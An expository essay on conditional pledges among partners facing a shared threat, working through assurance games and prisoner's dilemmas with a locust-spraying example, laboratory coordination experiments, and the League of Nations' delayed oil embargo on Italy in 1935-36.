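# Conditional commitments among partners facing a shared threat

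## What a conditional commitment is and when it can help

A conditional commitment is a pledge to act that applies only if specified others act or pledge to act. Such pledges are common among partners who face the same danger. For example, a state may offer to give up a weapon if its rivals do too, or a company that builds advanced AI may say it would slow down if its competitors did. The partners would all be better off if they all acted, but each has some reason to fear being the only one to act. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

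A shared threat is a danger that will harm every partner unless enough of them act against it. Pre-emptive action is anything they do about the threat before it causes harm. The partner that acts bears the burden immediately, while the protection comes later and goes partly to others. A pledge is binding if its maker cannot break it, or can break it only by accepting a penalty set in advance. An unconditional commitment is a pledge to act whatever the others do.

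### "If you act" and "if it happens"

A pledge can be conditional on what the partners do or on events in the world. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how AI research could help people and machines cooperate, describes both kinds of commitment. They are easy to confuse, but they serve different purposes.

Suppose two neighbouring countries could destroy locust eggs before they hatch. The pledge "We will spray if you spray" depends on what the partner does. "We will spray if surveys find more than a certain density of eggs" depends on an event, and an event agreed in advance for this purpose is called a trigger. A pledge with only a trigger is unconditional with respect to the partner, so once the eggs exceed that density, the country sprays even if it must do so alone. An enemy's conduct also counts as an event. A promise to fight if a third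 country attacks therefore has a trigger, but it leaves open whether the ally must fight too.

Many real pledges contain both conditions, as when a country promises to spray if egg density passes the mark, provided that its neighbour does too. Such a pledge can lie idle because the density stays low and no spraying is needed, or because the density is high but the neighbour holds back, in which case nobody sprays and the swarm comes. The trigger determines when the partners must act, and saves them from paying to fight a danger that never grows. Only the condition on the partner protects a country from spraying alone, and only that condition can cause a standstill when everyone can see the danger.

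It also matters whether the condition requires partners to have acted or only to have pledged. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an example used by Dafoe and colleagues, each participating US state commits to give all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same commitment. No state has to change its practice first, because the condition concerns only the other states' commitments. If a pledge instead depends on others having acted, someone has to act before any pledge takes effect.

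### An example with two partners

Two partners, A and B, each choose between acting and waiting. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 5, 5 | −4, 3 |
| **A waits** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both countries spray, each gains 5 after paying its costs. If neither does, each stays at 0. A country that sprays alone pays for it and still gets the neighbour's locusts, which leaves it 4 worse off. Its neighbour gains 3 because it faces a smaller swarm without paying anything.

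If B acts, A gets 5 by acting and 3 by waiting, so A should act. If B waits, A gets −4 by acting and 0 by waiting, so A should wait. The same holds for B. The game therefore has two equilibria, both acting and both waiting. In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing its choice alone. A game in which each party prefers to act if the others act and to wait if they wait is called an assurance game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are usually written R for acting together, T for waiting while the other acts, P for both waiting and S for acting alone. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines the stag hunt by the condition R > T ≥ P > S, which this game meets because 5 > 3 > 0 > −4.

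How sure of B does A have to be? Let p be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will act. Acting is then worth 5p − 4(1 − p) to A. Waiting is worth 3p, since it brings 3 if B acts and nothing otherwise. A should act when

5p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 3p,

which simplifies to 6p ≥ 4, or p ≥ 2/3. At even odds acting is worth 0.5 and waiting 1.5, so a partner with no idea what the other will do should wait, even though both would like joint action best. (Game theorists say that joint waiting is risk-dominant.)

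The threshold falls as the loss from acting alone shrinks. If a third country refunded part of the cost of spraying, so that a country acting alone lost only 1, A should act whenever it put B's chance of acting at 1/3 or more. In an assurance game, anything that reduces the potential loss to the partner who moves first makes joint action easier to reach.

### When waiting pays more than acting

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a country that waits while its neighbour sprays gains 6 instead of 3, perhaps because one country's spraying is enough to break up most of the swarm. If B acts, A now gets 5 by acting and 6 by waiting. If B waits, A still gets −4 by acting and 0 by waiting. Waiting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both countries to wait and get 0 each, although both would prefer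 joint action, which gives them 5 each.

If T is the payoff from waiting while the other acts, and p is the probability that B acts, A should act when p ≥ 4/(9 − T). This threshold is 2/3 at T = 3 and 4/5 at T = 4, and at T = 5 A would have to be certain that B will act. At T = 6 the formula gives 4/3, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so no amount of confidence in B would justify acting. Refunding a lone actor's losses in full would not change this, because acting would then be worth 5p and waiting 6p.

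The extra point is the reward for free-riding, or gaining from the others' action without contributing to it. A partner who waits in the assurance game also free-rides if the other acts, but loses 2 by doing so. The essay *Assurance game* sets out the reasoning that the economist Mancur Olson attributed to self-interested members of a group: the project will succeed or fail whatever I do; if it succeeds I enjoy the result, and if it fails I have saved my contribution. By that reasoning hardly any group would organise, but the essay points out that villages, parties and religious communities often do. It explains this by arguing that many people are "conditional altruists", who will contribute if they have grounds to think that enough others will.

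The payoffs in the table have to include everything the partners care about, including fairness and reputation. If a partner would gain 6 in money by free-riding, but would mind letting the other down enough to take more than 1 point off that payoff, that partner is playing an assurance game. It can be hard for an outsider to tell which game two partners are playing.

### What a pledge does in each game

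Suppose A pledges to act if B acts, and can see what B has done before making its own move. In the assurance game the pledge does not need to be binding, because once B has acted, A gets 5 by acting and only 3 by not acting. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that a threat to fight if attacked may only communicate one's own incentives, and A's pledge does the same. If B believes the pledge, it expects 5 from acting and 0 from not acting, so it acts.

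A non-binding pledge is weaker if the two partners have to move at the same time. A partner that secretly intends to wait still gains if the other acts, getting 3 instead of 0, so it has a motive to pledge insincerely. The pledge may still be some evidence of what A will do. If it raises B's estimate of the probability that A will act from p = 0.5 to 0.7, that is enough for B to act.

In the prisoner's dilemma a non-binding pledge fails even when A can see B's move. After B has acted, A can have 5 by keeping its word or 6 by breaking it. B can work this out, expects to end up with −4, and waits. Schelling's example is two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Each has a temptation to cheat if the other pays first, and each one's expectation of the other's cheating stands in the way of any agreement. (He suggests splitting the sum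 into many small payments, so that neither person ever risks more than one of them.)

Suppose instead that A is bound by its pledge and will forfeit 2 points if it waits after B has acted. Breaking the pledge now leaves A with 4 points and keeping it brings 5, so A will keep it. B again compares 5 for acting with 0 for waiting. Neither side can gain from free-riding, A because of the forfeit and B because A will not act until B has. Any forfeit above 1 point is enough, and a smaller one has no effect on A's choice. Schelling also treats a commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to its own options, and notes that a penalty too small to change the choice is a loss the player would avoid taking on.

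B does not need to trust the pledge completely. If q is the chance that A will honour it, acting is worth 5q − 4(1 − q) to B, and waiting is worth 0, because A will then wait as well. B should therefore act if q is at least 4/9. This threshold is the same in both games, and it is well below the 2/3 that B needed in the assurance game when neither party had made a promise.

If A instead pledges to act whatever happens, B does best in the assurance game by acting too, which gives it 5 rather than 3, and A loses nothing by the pledge. In the prisoner's dilemma, B does best by not acting, which gives it 6 and leaves A with −4. Dafoe and colleagues likewise note that a commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does is sufficient to solve the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional commitment is not. They add that one-sided conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct,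 probably because they tie the maker to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

A partner that is sure it is in an assurance game therefore doesn't need the condition, since a binding promise to go ahead regardless would be enough. The condition protects a partner that has misjudged the other side. If A thinks B's payoff from waiting is 3 but it is actually 6, A loses 4 points with an unconditional pledge and nothing with a conditional one.

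### Schelling on promises and conditional choice

For Schelling, a promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and the parties need one "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". Being able to make a promise is an asset. He gives the example of corporations' legal "right" to be sued, which lets them borrow money and sign contracts, since nobody would deal with a company that could walk away from its obligations. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A is likewise better off for being open to punishment.

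Schelling distinguishes committing to a choice from committing to a conditional choice, in which one's move depends on the other's. "I will act if and only if you act" is a conditional choice that combines a promise to act if the other acts with a threat to wait if the other waits. Schelling works through a game in which a player has to bind itself to both, because in each case it would rather do the opposite of what it has said. In the two-partner example, A prefers to wait if B waits, so the threat needs no binding in either game. The promise needs binding only in the prisoner's dilemma.

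Schelling argues that if the partners in a prisoner's dilemma move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. If they move in turn, only the second mover needs to be able to make one, and that promise must be conditional on what the first mover does. So if only one partner can bind itself, they can still escape the dilemma by agreeing that the other goes first.

In his account, enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether a breach has occurred. He thought detection was much of the trouble with the disarmament proposals of the 1950s, since even guaranteed punishment is no use against cheating that no one can detect. In the example, if B's complaint succeeds only half the time when A cheats, A's forfeit has to exceed 2 points, where 1 was enough before.

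### Sen on assurance, and more than two partners

The contrast between the many-person forms of the two games goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's paper on saving for the future, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). As Hammond (2008) recounts in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Sen described an "isolation paradox", which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and an "assurance problem", in which cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate. Universal defection is the only equilibrium in the isolation paradox. The assurance problem also has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, but the players lack enough confidence in each other to reach it.

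That confidence is harder to reach as the number of partners grows. If the payoffs of the assurance game stay the same but A now needs ten partners to act instead of just B, it still needs a probability of 2/3 that all ten will act. If A judges each partner separately and treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 96 per cent sure of each one.

Hammond also considers how to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. In a large population, one player's conduct hardly changes the share who cooperate, so a reward that rises smoothly with that share may well leave defection the better choice. The payoff from cooperating has to jump when everyone cooperates. Binding pledges to act only if everyone else acts would produce such a jump, because each partner's decision would then determine whether the others act at all, but they would also give every partner a veto.

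In the remaining case, both partners make the pledge and neither has to move first. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) treat "I go on vacation if you go" as a rule that assigns one's own action to each action of the other person. If both people adopt this rule, two outcomes are consistent with it: both go, or both stay at home. The formal model selects, by convention, the outcome that is better for everyone, and they suggest that a computer or a trusted third party might apply such rules in practice. They also prove that in any two-person game, conditional strategies can sustain exactly those outcomes that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a partner can guarantee itself 0 by waiting, so conditional strategies can sustain joint action, which gives each partner 5, but also joint waiting.

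## Why conditional promises can leave every partner waiting

Suppose both countries in the locust example announce "I will spray if you spray", and neither sprays all season. Both have kept their promises, just as they would have if both had sprayed. A promise is broken only if one country sprays and the other doesn't, so the two promises don't determine whether both spray or neither does.

More partners make the gap wider. Suppose ten countries each promise to spray if at least five others do. They all keep their promises whether all ten spray or none does. Even if four spray on their own initiative, the other six can wait without breaking their promises, because each sees only four others spraying.

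Bastianello and Ismail's formal model avoids this problem with a convention that selects the better outcome. Partners without such a convention have to guess what the others expect, and for several reasons that guess may lead them to wait.

### Why waiting is the safer guess

When a game has two equilibria, one may be better for everyone while the other is safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the safer one risk-dominant. In a two-player game, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would take by departing from it alone. If both countries are spraying, a country that stops falls from 5 to 3 and loses 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. If both are waiting, a country that sprays alone falls from 0 to −4 and loses 4, so the product is 4 × 4 = 16. Joint waiting is therefore risk-dominant.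 From the same losses, a country should spray only if it thinks the chance that the other will spray is at least 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3.

Higher stakes do not necessarily help. Suppose B's spraying became worth 100 points more to A, whether or not A sprayed too, and likewise for B. Each country would then get 105 points if both sprayed and still get 0 if both waited. But a country that stopped spraying while the other continued would still lose 2 points, going from 105 to 103, and A would still need to be 2/3 sure that B would spray.

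People drift towards waiting in such games. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play three assurance games for money, over ten rounds with changing partners. To make acting worthwhile, players needed 2/3 confidence that their partner would act in the mildest game, as in the locust example, and 7/8 in the harshest. When the players could not communicate, both acted in only 21 per cent of pairings in the mildest game and 17 per cent in the harshest. Across the three games, joint waiting rose from 30 per cent of pairings in the first two rounds to 55 per cent in the last two.

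The problem gets worse as the number of partners grows. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) is the standard demonstration. It used a minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses an effort level and everyone's return depends on the lowest level in the group, much as the slowest worker sets the speed of a production line. According to a teaching note by the company MobLab, the game has seven levels and seven equilibria, one for each level that everyone might choose. The equilibrium where everyone chooses 7 is the best and the riskiest, while a player who chooses 1 takes no risk. Small groups with fixed members converged on the best outcome, but large groups did not.

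A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each extra step of effort lowers a player's payoff by 1, and each step by which the group's minimum rises adds 2 to every member's payoff. An extra step is worth taking if the chance that everyone else will go as high is above 1/2. A player with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of that partner, while a player with fifteen partners who decide independently needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of each. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what other players will do.

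### Promises that anyone would make

If A holds back only because B might wait, B can announce that it will act, but the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that A may learn nothing from such an announcement. In the locust example, B wants A to spray whether or not B intends to spray itself. If B sprays, it gets 5 when A also sprays and −4 when A waits. If B waits, it gets 3 when A sprays and 0 when A also waits. B therefore has a reason to announce "I will spray" whatever it intends, and since A can work this out, A is left with the doubts it had before.

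*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties that a credible message might have. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to act has neither property in the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game like the one with the locusts, the promise is self-committing, because B would rather spray than wait if it expects A to spray, but it is not self-signalling.

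Aumann's argument fails if a partner that waits gains nothing from the other's action. Suppose B got 0 from waiting whether or not A sprayed. If B planned to wait, it would have no motive to mislead A, so its promise would be informative. The argument also does not apply if A can watch B act before choosing, because A then does not need B's promise.

Another objection is that Aumann's reasoning depends on the order in which B makes its decisions. The reasoning is compelling if B has already decided to wait and is only choosing what to announce. But B may choose its announcement first and its action afterwards. If B then expects A to believe the announcement, its best choice is to do what it announced. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring about joint action.

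The experiments partly support each side. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports results from 160 people recruited at the University of Manchester. In the sessions with communication, both players announced their intentions simultaneously before choosing. In the first game, a player who waited received 800 points whatever the other did, so there was no motive to deceive. Both players acted 70 per cent of the time with announcements and 2 per cent without. In the second game, a player who waited received 900 points if the other acted and 700 if not, which is the situation Aumann had in mind. Both players acted 18.5 per cent of the time with announcements and 5.5 per cent without. Players promised to act about equally often in the two games. When both had promised, however, more than 96 per cent of choices honoured the promise in the first game, compared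 with fewer than half in the second.

Charness found far more honesty in an experiment where one player in each pair sent a written note stating an intention. The sender had Aumann's motive to deceive in all three of his games, yet 282 of the 315 pairs in which the note promised action acted jointly. When senders had to choose their move before writing the note, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction, much as Farrell had suggested. Payoffs do not explain the difference between Manchester and Barcelona, because the Aumann-type game in Manchester and the harshest game in Barcelona both required a confidence of 7/8. It is also not obvious that one speaker is better than two, since in an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Charness summarises, one-way messages produced joint action in 53 per cent of cases and two-way messages in 90 per cent. These results suggest that promises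 of this kind often help, but by an amount that is hard to predict. They hardly help in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79 per cent of Charness's senders promised to act but only about one in ten of those did.

### Messages that may not arrive

Partners who are honest and want the same thing can still stall if they can't be sure their messages get through. *Common knowledge revisited*, a paper on reasoning about knowledge, traces the best-known version of this problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy whom they can defeat only by attacking together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. General A sends word to attack at dawn.

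| Last message to arrive | What its arrival adds | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposal | B knows the plan | A does not know that B knows |
| B's confirmation | A knows that B knows | B does not know that the confirmation arrived |
| A's reply | B knows that A knows that B knows | A does not know that the reply arrived |

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that each further message adds another layer of "A knows that B knows", but no number of messages adds all the layers. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that generals who must never attack alone can attack only when the attack is common knowledge. Unreliable messengers cannot create common knowledge, so these generals never attack.

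Working backwards shows why. If the plan were for both generals to attack after exactly six messages had arrived, the sender of the sixth could not tell whether it had arrived, and so would have to be ready to attack even if it had not. The other general would then have to attack too, since neither may attack alone, so the sixth message would be unnecessary. The same reasoning makes the fifth message unnecessary, and then each earlier one, until the generals attack without exchanging any messages. This contradicts the assumption that they had no plan to begin with.

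The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) tests whether partners who can tolerate a small risk of attacking alone do better than partners who refuse ever to do so. In a version with locusts, only country A's surveyors can tell whether there are eggs in the ground, and spraying in a year without eggs wastes money whatever country B does. If A finds eggs, its computer notifies B's. B's computer confirms automatically, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance ε of being lost.

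1. If B has received nothing, the year is very probably free of locusts, so B waits.
2. Suppose A has found eggs and sent its notice, but has received no confirmation. Either the notice went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was the notice is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. In that case B has heard nothing and is waiting. A's estimate that B will act is therefore below 1/2, and A needs 2/3, so A waits.
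3. Suppose B has received the notice and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. It is again slightly more likely that B's own message went missing than that A's next one did. If B's message went missing, A is in the position described in step 2 and is waiting. B's estimate that A will act is below 1/2, so B waits.

The same reasoning applies however many messages are exchanged, so the countries wait even after a hundred have arrived. This result depends on risk dominance. If a third country covered enough of the loss to lower the required confidence to 1/3, confidence just under 1/2 would be enough to act. A could then act on finding eggs and B on receiving the notice, and neither would gain by doing otherwise.

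People who reason only a step or two ahead may well act after a couple of confirmations. But *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) shows that the result for two computers also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly, as long as they never all meet together.

How news spreads matters more than how many times the partners confirm it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the back-and-forth with a mediator who informs both players, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In the locust example, suppose a mediator notifies both countries and each notice has an independent chance ε of going missing. A country that receives its notice is 1 − ε sure that the other has too. It can act if 1 − ε is at least 2/3, so the countries can tolerate losing up to a third of the notices. In an experiment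 also summarised by Charness, Cachon and Camerer changed the payoffs so that only high coordination would leave players with a profit. Groups moved to higher levels of coordination if the change was common knowledge, but not if players learned of it privately.

### Waiting to see who else joins

A partner whose pledge depends on what others have actually done can put off acting until it has seen more. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is willing to spray once A has sprayed, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B would never spray. A gains 5 if both spray and loses 4 if it sprays alone, so going first is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.1 to A. If A waits and a willing B goes first, A can follow and gain 5, and if B is unwilling, A loses nothing. Going second is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 0.4 more than going first. But if B also waits to gain the extra 0.4, neither sprays and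 both get nothing.

In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study this kind of delay in a group of any size. At least m of the n members must join for the group to succeed, and success is worth the same to every member. Members have different costs of joining, and each knows only their own. In each period, those who have not joined decide whether to do so, and nobody can withdraw. A member may wait in the hope that others will do the work, or to find out whether joining would be useful or wasted.

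If one volunteer is enough, the only harm is delay. Members who face a light burden volunteer early, members accept heavier burdens as time passes, and somebody eventually volunteers if the goal is worth the burden to at least one of them. If the group needs two or more volunteers, the process can stop for good. When nobody comes forward, members can't tell whether the others are procrastinating or find the burden too heavy. They become more pessimistic about the burdens faced by those who remain, and after a slow start they may give up even though enough of them would have gained from success. Unless everyone knows that all members might be willing, the group has some chance of getting stuck in every equilibrium of the model.

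In the model, whether a very large group can succeed almost at once depends on how fast the share of members that must join shrinks as the group grows. Let α be that share and n the number of members. For immediate success, the highest cost at which a member still joins must roughly equal the chance that this member's joining makes the difference. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, that cost is also about equal to α, the share who join. The chance of making the difference is of the order of 1/√(αn). Setting α equal to 1/√(αn) gives α³ = 1/n, so the critical share is of the order of the cube root of 1/n. If the required share shrinks faster than this as the group grows, there is an equilibrium in which the group succeeds almost at once. If it shrinks more slowly, or stays fixed, the expected benefit falls to zero in every equilibrium. For a group that becomes a thousand times larger,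 the number who must join can therefore grow only about a hundredfold if the group is still to succeed almost at once. This result is about limits and gives no cut-off for, say, a dozen governments, but it suggests that even a modest required percentage may not be easy to reach.

Similar delays occur with treaties. Battaglini and Palfrey note that countries took an average of 810 days to ratify the 1992 United Nations climate convention, although part of that delay may be due to slow legislatures rather than strategy.

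### When partners do not know how much action is enough

Many shared threats have a danger point, and partners may agree that they must stay clear of it without knowing where it is. Milinski and colleagues created a game in 2008 to study such cases. Six players each receive €40, and in each of ten rounds they can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they risk losing it all. Everyone giving €2 in every round is an equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing.

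In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used this game to test non-binding pledges, with 240 students and a 50 per cent chance of loss. The computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In some groups, players could announce their intended contributions after rounds 3 and 7. Where players started equal, five of ten groups reached the target without pledges and seven of ten with them. In other groups, the computer had made half of the players pay €4 a round at the start while the rest paid nothing and so stayed richer. Two of ten of these unequal groups succeeded without pledges and six of ten with them. With so few groups, the evidence for an effect is only suggestive. The players did largely keep their promises. In the equal groups, the six players together pledged an average of €29.6 for the last three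 rounds and gave €30.

The players in that experiment knew the target exactly. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players do not know it. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each, and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

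When the threshold was 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips and cost €6. This was an assurance game, because a player who expected the others to buy their shares did better to spend €6 than to lose €15. In other groups the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and this uncertainty turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each member, or €0.20 with the ordinary return added. An expensive chip was therefore worth €2.00 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the player who paid €1.00 for it.

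Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe, including all ten for which the size of the loss was uncertain. In both failures, a single player had bought far less than promised. All 20 groups that did not know the threshold met catastrophe. They had proposed higher totals than the other groups, about 166 chips on average, and then bought fewer than 80. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as much as they had pledged, but 82 per cent bought less than they had pledged when the threshold was unknown and the loss was known.

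Better measurement of the threshold helps only if it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40 per cent did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone and colleagues tested a warning that arrived halfway through a ten-round game. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent raised that much, but when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 per cent did. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 increased the share to 70 per cent, though with ten groups in each condition the improvement could be chance. A warning that narrowed it only to $84–156 made little difference.

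Partners can all believe in the danger and promise to act if the others do, yet those promises may still have little effect. A pledge such as "I will do enough if you do enough" is weak when nobody can say how much is enough.

### Conditions chosen because they will fail

A partner may also attach a condition because it doubts that the others will meet it. It then gets credit for being willing to act, with little risk of having to. Suppose the credit is worth r, acting would leave the partner worse off by k, and the condition has a chance s of being met. The partner can expect to gain from the pledge if r is greater than s × k, even if it would have to act once the condition was met. With k = 4 and a 5 per cent chance that every other partner will join, any credit worth more than 0.2 is enough. A demand for unanimity suits this purpose well, because one refusal releases everyone and the blame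 falls on whoever refused.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar offer between two firms that dominate a market. One firm proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." That firm would like its rival to cut production even if it doesn't intend to cut its own, because it would then earn more for at least one period. The rival therefore can't tell from the offer alone whether the firm means it.

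Laboratory evidence for this motive is indirect. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who did not know the threshold saw their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. This shows that people use non-binding statements tactically, but not that they choose conditions in the hope that they will fail. Outsiders may learn more from what a partner does after pledging. A partner that wants joint action has reason to help the others meet its condition and to relax it if they come close, while one that wanted an excuse not to act has reason to add a new requirement.

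### Going first and taking small steps

If every partner has promised to act once others do, the simplest way to end the waiting is for one of them to act first. Once partner A acts, partner B can no longer keep its promise by waiting. One partner's action can also start a chain. Suppose one of ten partners will act regardless, another will act once one partner has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up acting. But if the partner that would have acted after one other waits for two instead, only the first partner acts.

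The experiment by Tavoni and colleagues fits the idea that early action matters. In round 4, the first in which players could choose, members of groups that succeeded gave €1.92 on average and members of groups that failed gave €1.25. In the unequal groups, the richer players gave €3.17 in that round where the group succeeded and €2.06 where it failed. Nobody assigned players to lead, so part of the pattern may be that generous groups give more early and are also more likely to succeed. Still, poorer players were unwilling to make up for richer players who held back, which suggests that the partner best able to bear a loss should go first.

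Going first is dangerous if the others are really in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader can limit the danger by committing a little at a time, just as Schelling suggested that two donors to the Red Cross split their gifts into small payments. Suppose the two countries divide the spraying into ten equal districts, and A sprays one and then stops unless B matches it. If B does not, A loses 0.4 instead of 4. If B matches every step, A ends up with 5. If q is the chance that B will match, starting is worthwhile when 5q − 0.4(1 − q) is at least 0, so q need only be about 7 per cent. If A had to spray everything at once, q would have to be at least 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

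Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) tested incremental commitment in the laboratory in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*. In each of ten rounds, five players had 90 seconds to move tokens from a private account to a group account. A token in the group account paid every member a third of its value, so a selfish player would have given nothing. Some groups could move tokens back before time ran out, while in others every contribution was irrevocable. When players could see everyone's contributions, giving fell from round to round in the groups that could take tokens back and stayed fairly steady in the groups that could not.

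In a second experiment, players saw only the lowest or only the highest contribution in their group. Average giving rose over time only when players saw the lowest contribution and could not take back their steps. Three of the five groups playing under these conditions reached contributions of 60 to 100 per cent in the later rounds, while the other two fell below 10 per cent. Players in the successful groups stayed about one token above the minimum, so nobody was far ahead of the rest.

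A single player who refuses to give keeps the minimum contribution low, and the others then stop giving too. In one of the two groups that failed, a player contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds and said afterwards that this was the dominant strategy. Matching small steps protects each partner from giving much more than the others, but it lets the least willing partner limit how much they all give. It also works only if the action can be divided into steps and finished before the danger arrives.

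## Europe in the 1930s: pledges that waited on a partner

Between 1933 and 1939, Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy overturned much of the settlement that followed the First World War. The countries they threatened often waited for a partner before acting. Each had reasons to fear acting alone, but many of their governments also had reasons not to act at all. A minister who claimed to be waiting for an ally may have been sincere or may have been using the ally as an excuse. Whether the government tried to get that ally to act is better evidence than what it said.

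### Oil for Italy, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had founded to keep the peace. Its Covenant obliged members to break off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its rules. On 19 October the members agreed on a list of exports to withhold from Italy. The list, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, left out oil. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* notes that it also left out steel, pig iron, copper and cotton, and quotes Winston Churchill's complaint that the League had banned aluminium, almost the only metal that Italy had in surplus.

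On 6 November the Committee of Eighteen, the League body in charge of sanctions, accepted an embargo on oil and coal in principle. According to Papers Past's *Oil Sanctions*, a news report from later that month, the embargo would start only if an investigation showed it could work, and much depended on countries outside the League. The most important of these was the United States.

The League's members worried mainly that American companies might sell Italy more oil than usual. In 1934 the United States supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's petrol imports, according to Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*. Italy would lose more than nine-tenths of its imports if American companies kept to that level and every other supplier stopped. But if American companies sold more, they could replace much of what the League's members withheld, and the members would have given up their own sales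 for little effect.

Each side knew that its decision affected the other's. An American diplomat in Geneva, whose letter ibiblio reproduces, reported that if the United States cut its shipments, the League's members would feel it "morally imperative" to impose the embargo. But no law let the American government limit oil sales, and Congress was reluctant to pass one. The *Manchester Guardian* argued that the League should go first because this would strengthen Americans who did not want their country to supply an unjust war.

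Neither side went first. The Committee of Eighteen planned to discuss oil on 28 November, but the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, proposed a postponement, citing political troubles at home. In December Laval and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, drew up a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of Ethiopia. Hansard (1935), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the committee heard about the plan on 12 December. Soon afterwards the committee postponed the oil embargo indefinitely, according to Papers Past's *Oil Embargo*, and Ethiopia rejected the plan. The committee did not appoint experts to study the embargo until 22 January 1936, eleven weeks after accepting it in principle.

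The experts' main conclusion, reported on 12 February, was that a League embargo would become effective in three to three and a half months with American help, according to a chronology on ibiblio. American diplomats had expected them to find that an embargo would fail if outsiders kept selling, a telegram published by the U.S. State Department shows. The experts also considered a ban on tankers, but found that Italy could carry about half of what it needed in its own ships and the rest in other countries' ships, at greater expense, according to another State Department telegram.

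Even if the embargo had begun that day, it would not have taken hold until mid-May, after Italian troops had entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. An embargo that began with the other sanctions on 18 November might have taken hold by late February or early March, if Italy's stocks were similar then. The wait therefore used up most of the time in which a shortage could have affected the war. Mussolini is supposed to have told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have made him withdraw within a week. The experts' figures make that hard to believe, although the prospect of a shortage might have changed his plans before the oil ran out.

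The condition made sense for a country like Romania, a League member that sold Italy a great deal of oil and could have lost the trade for nothing. It explains less about Britain and France, which both feared that Mussolini would answer an oil embargo with war and hoped to keep him as an ally against Germany. Britain could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships without Washington's help, but chose not to.

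The British government had public support for economic measures. In an unofficial national ballot whose results came out in June 1935, about ten million people supported them, though fewer than seven million supported military ones. Hoare lost his post because of public anger at the December plan.

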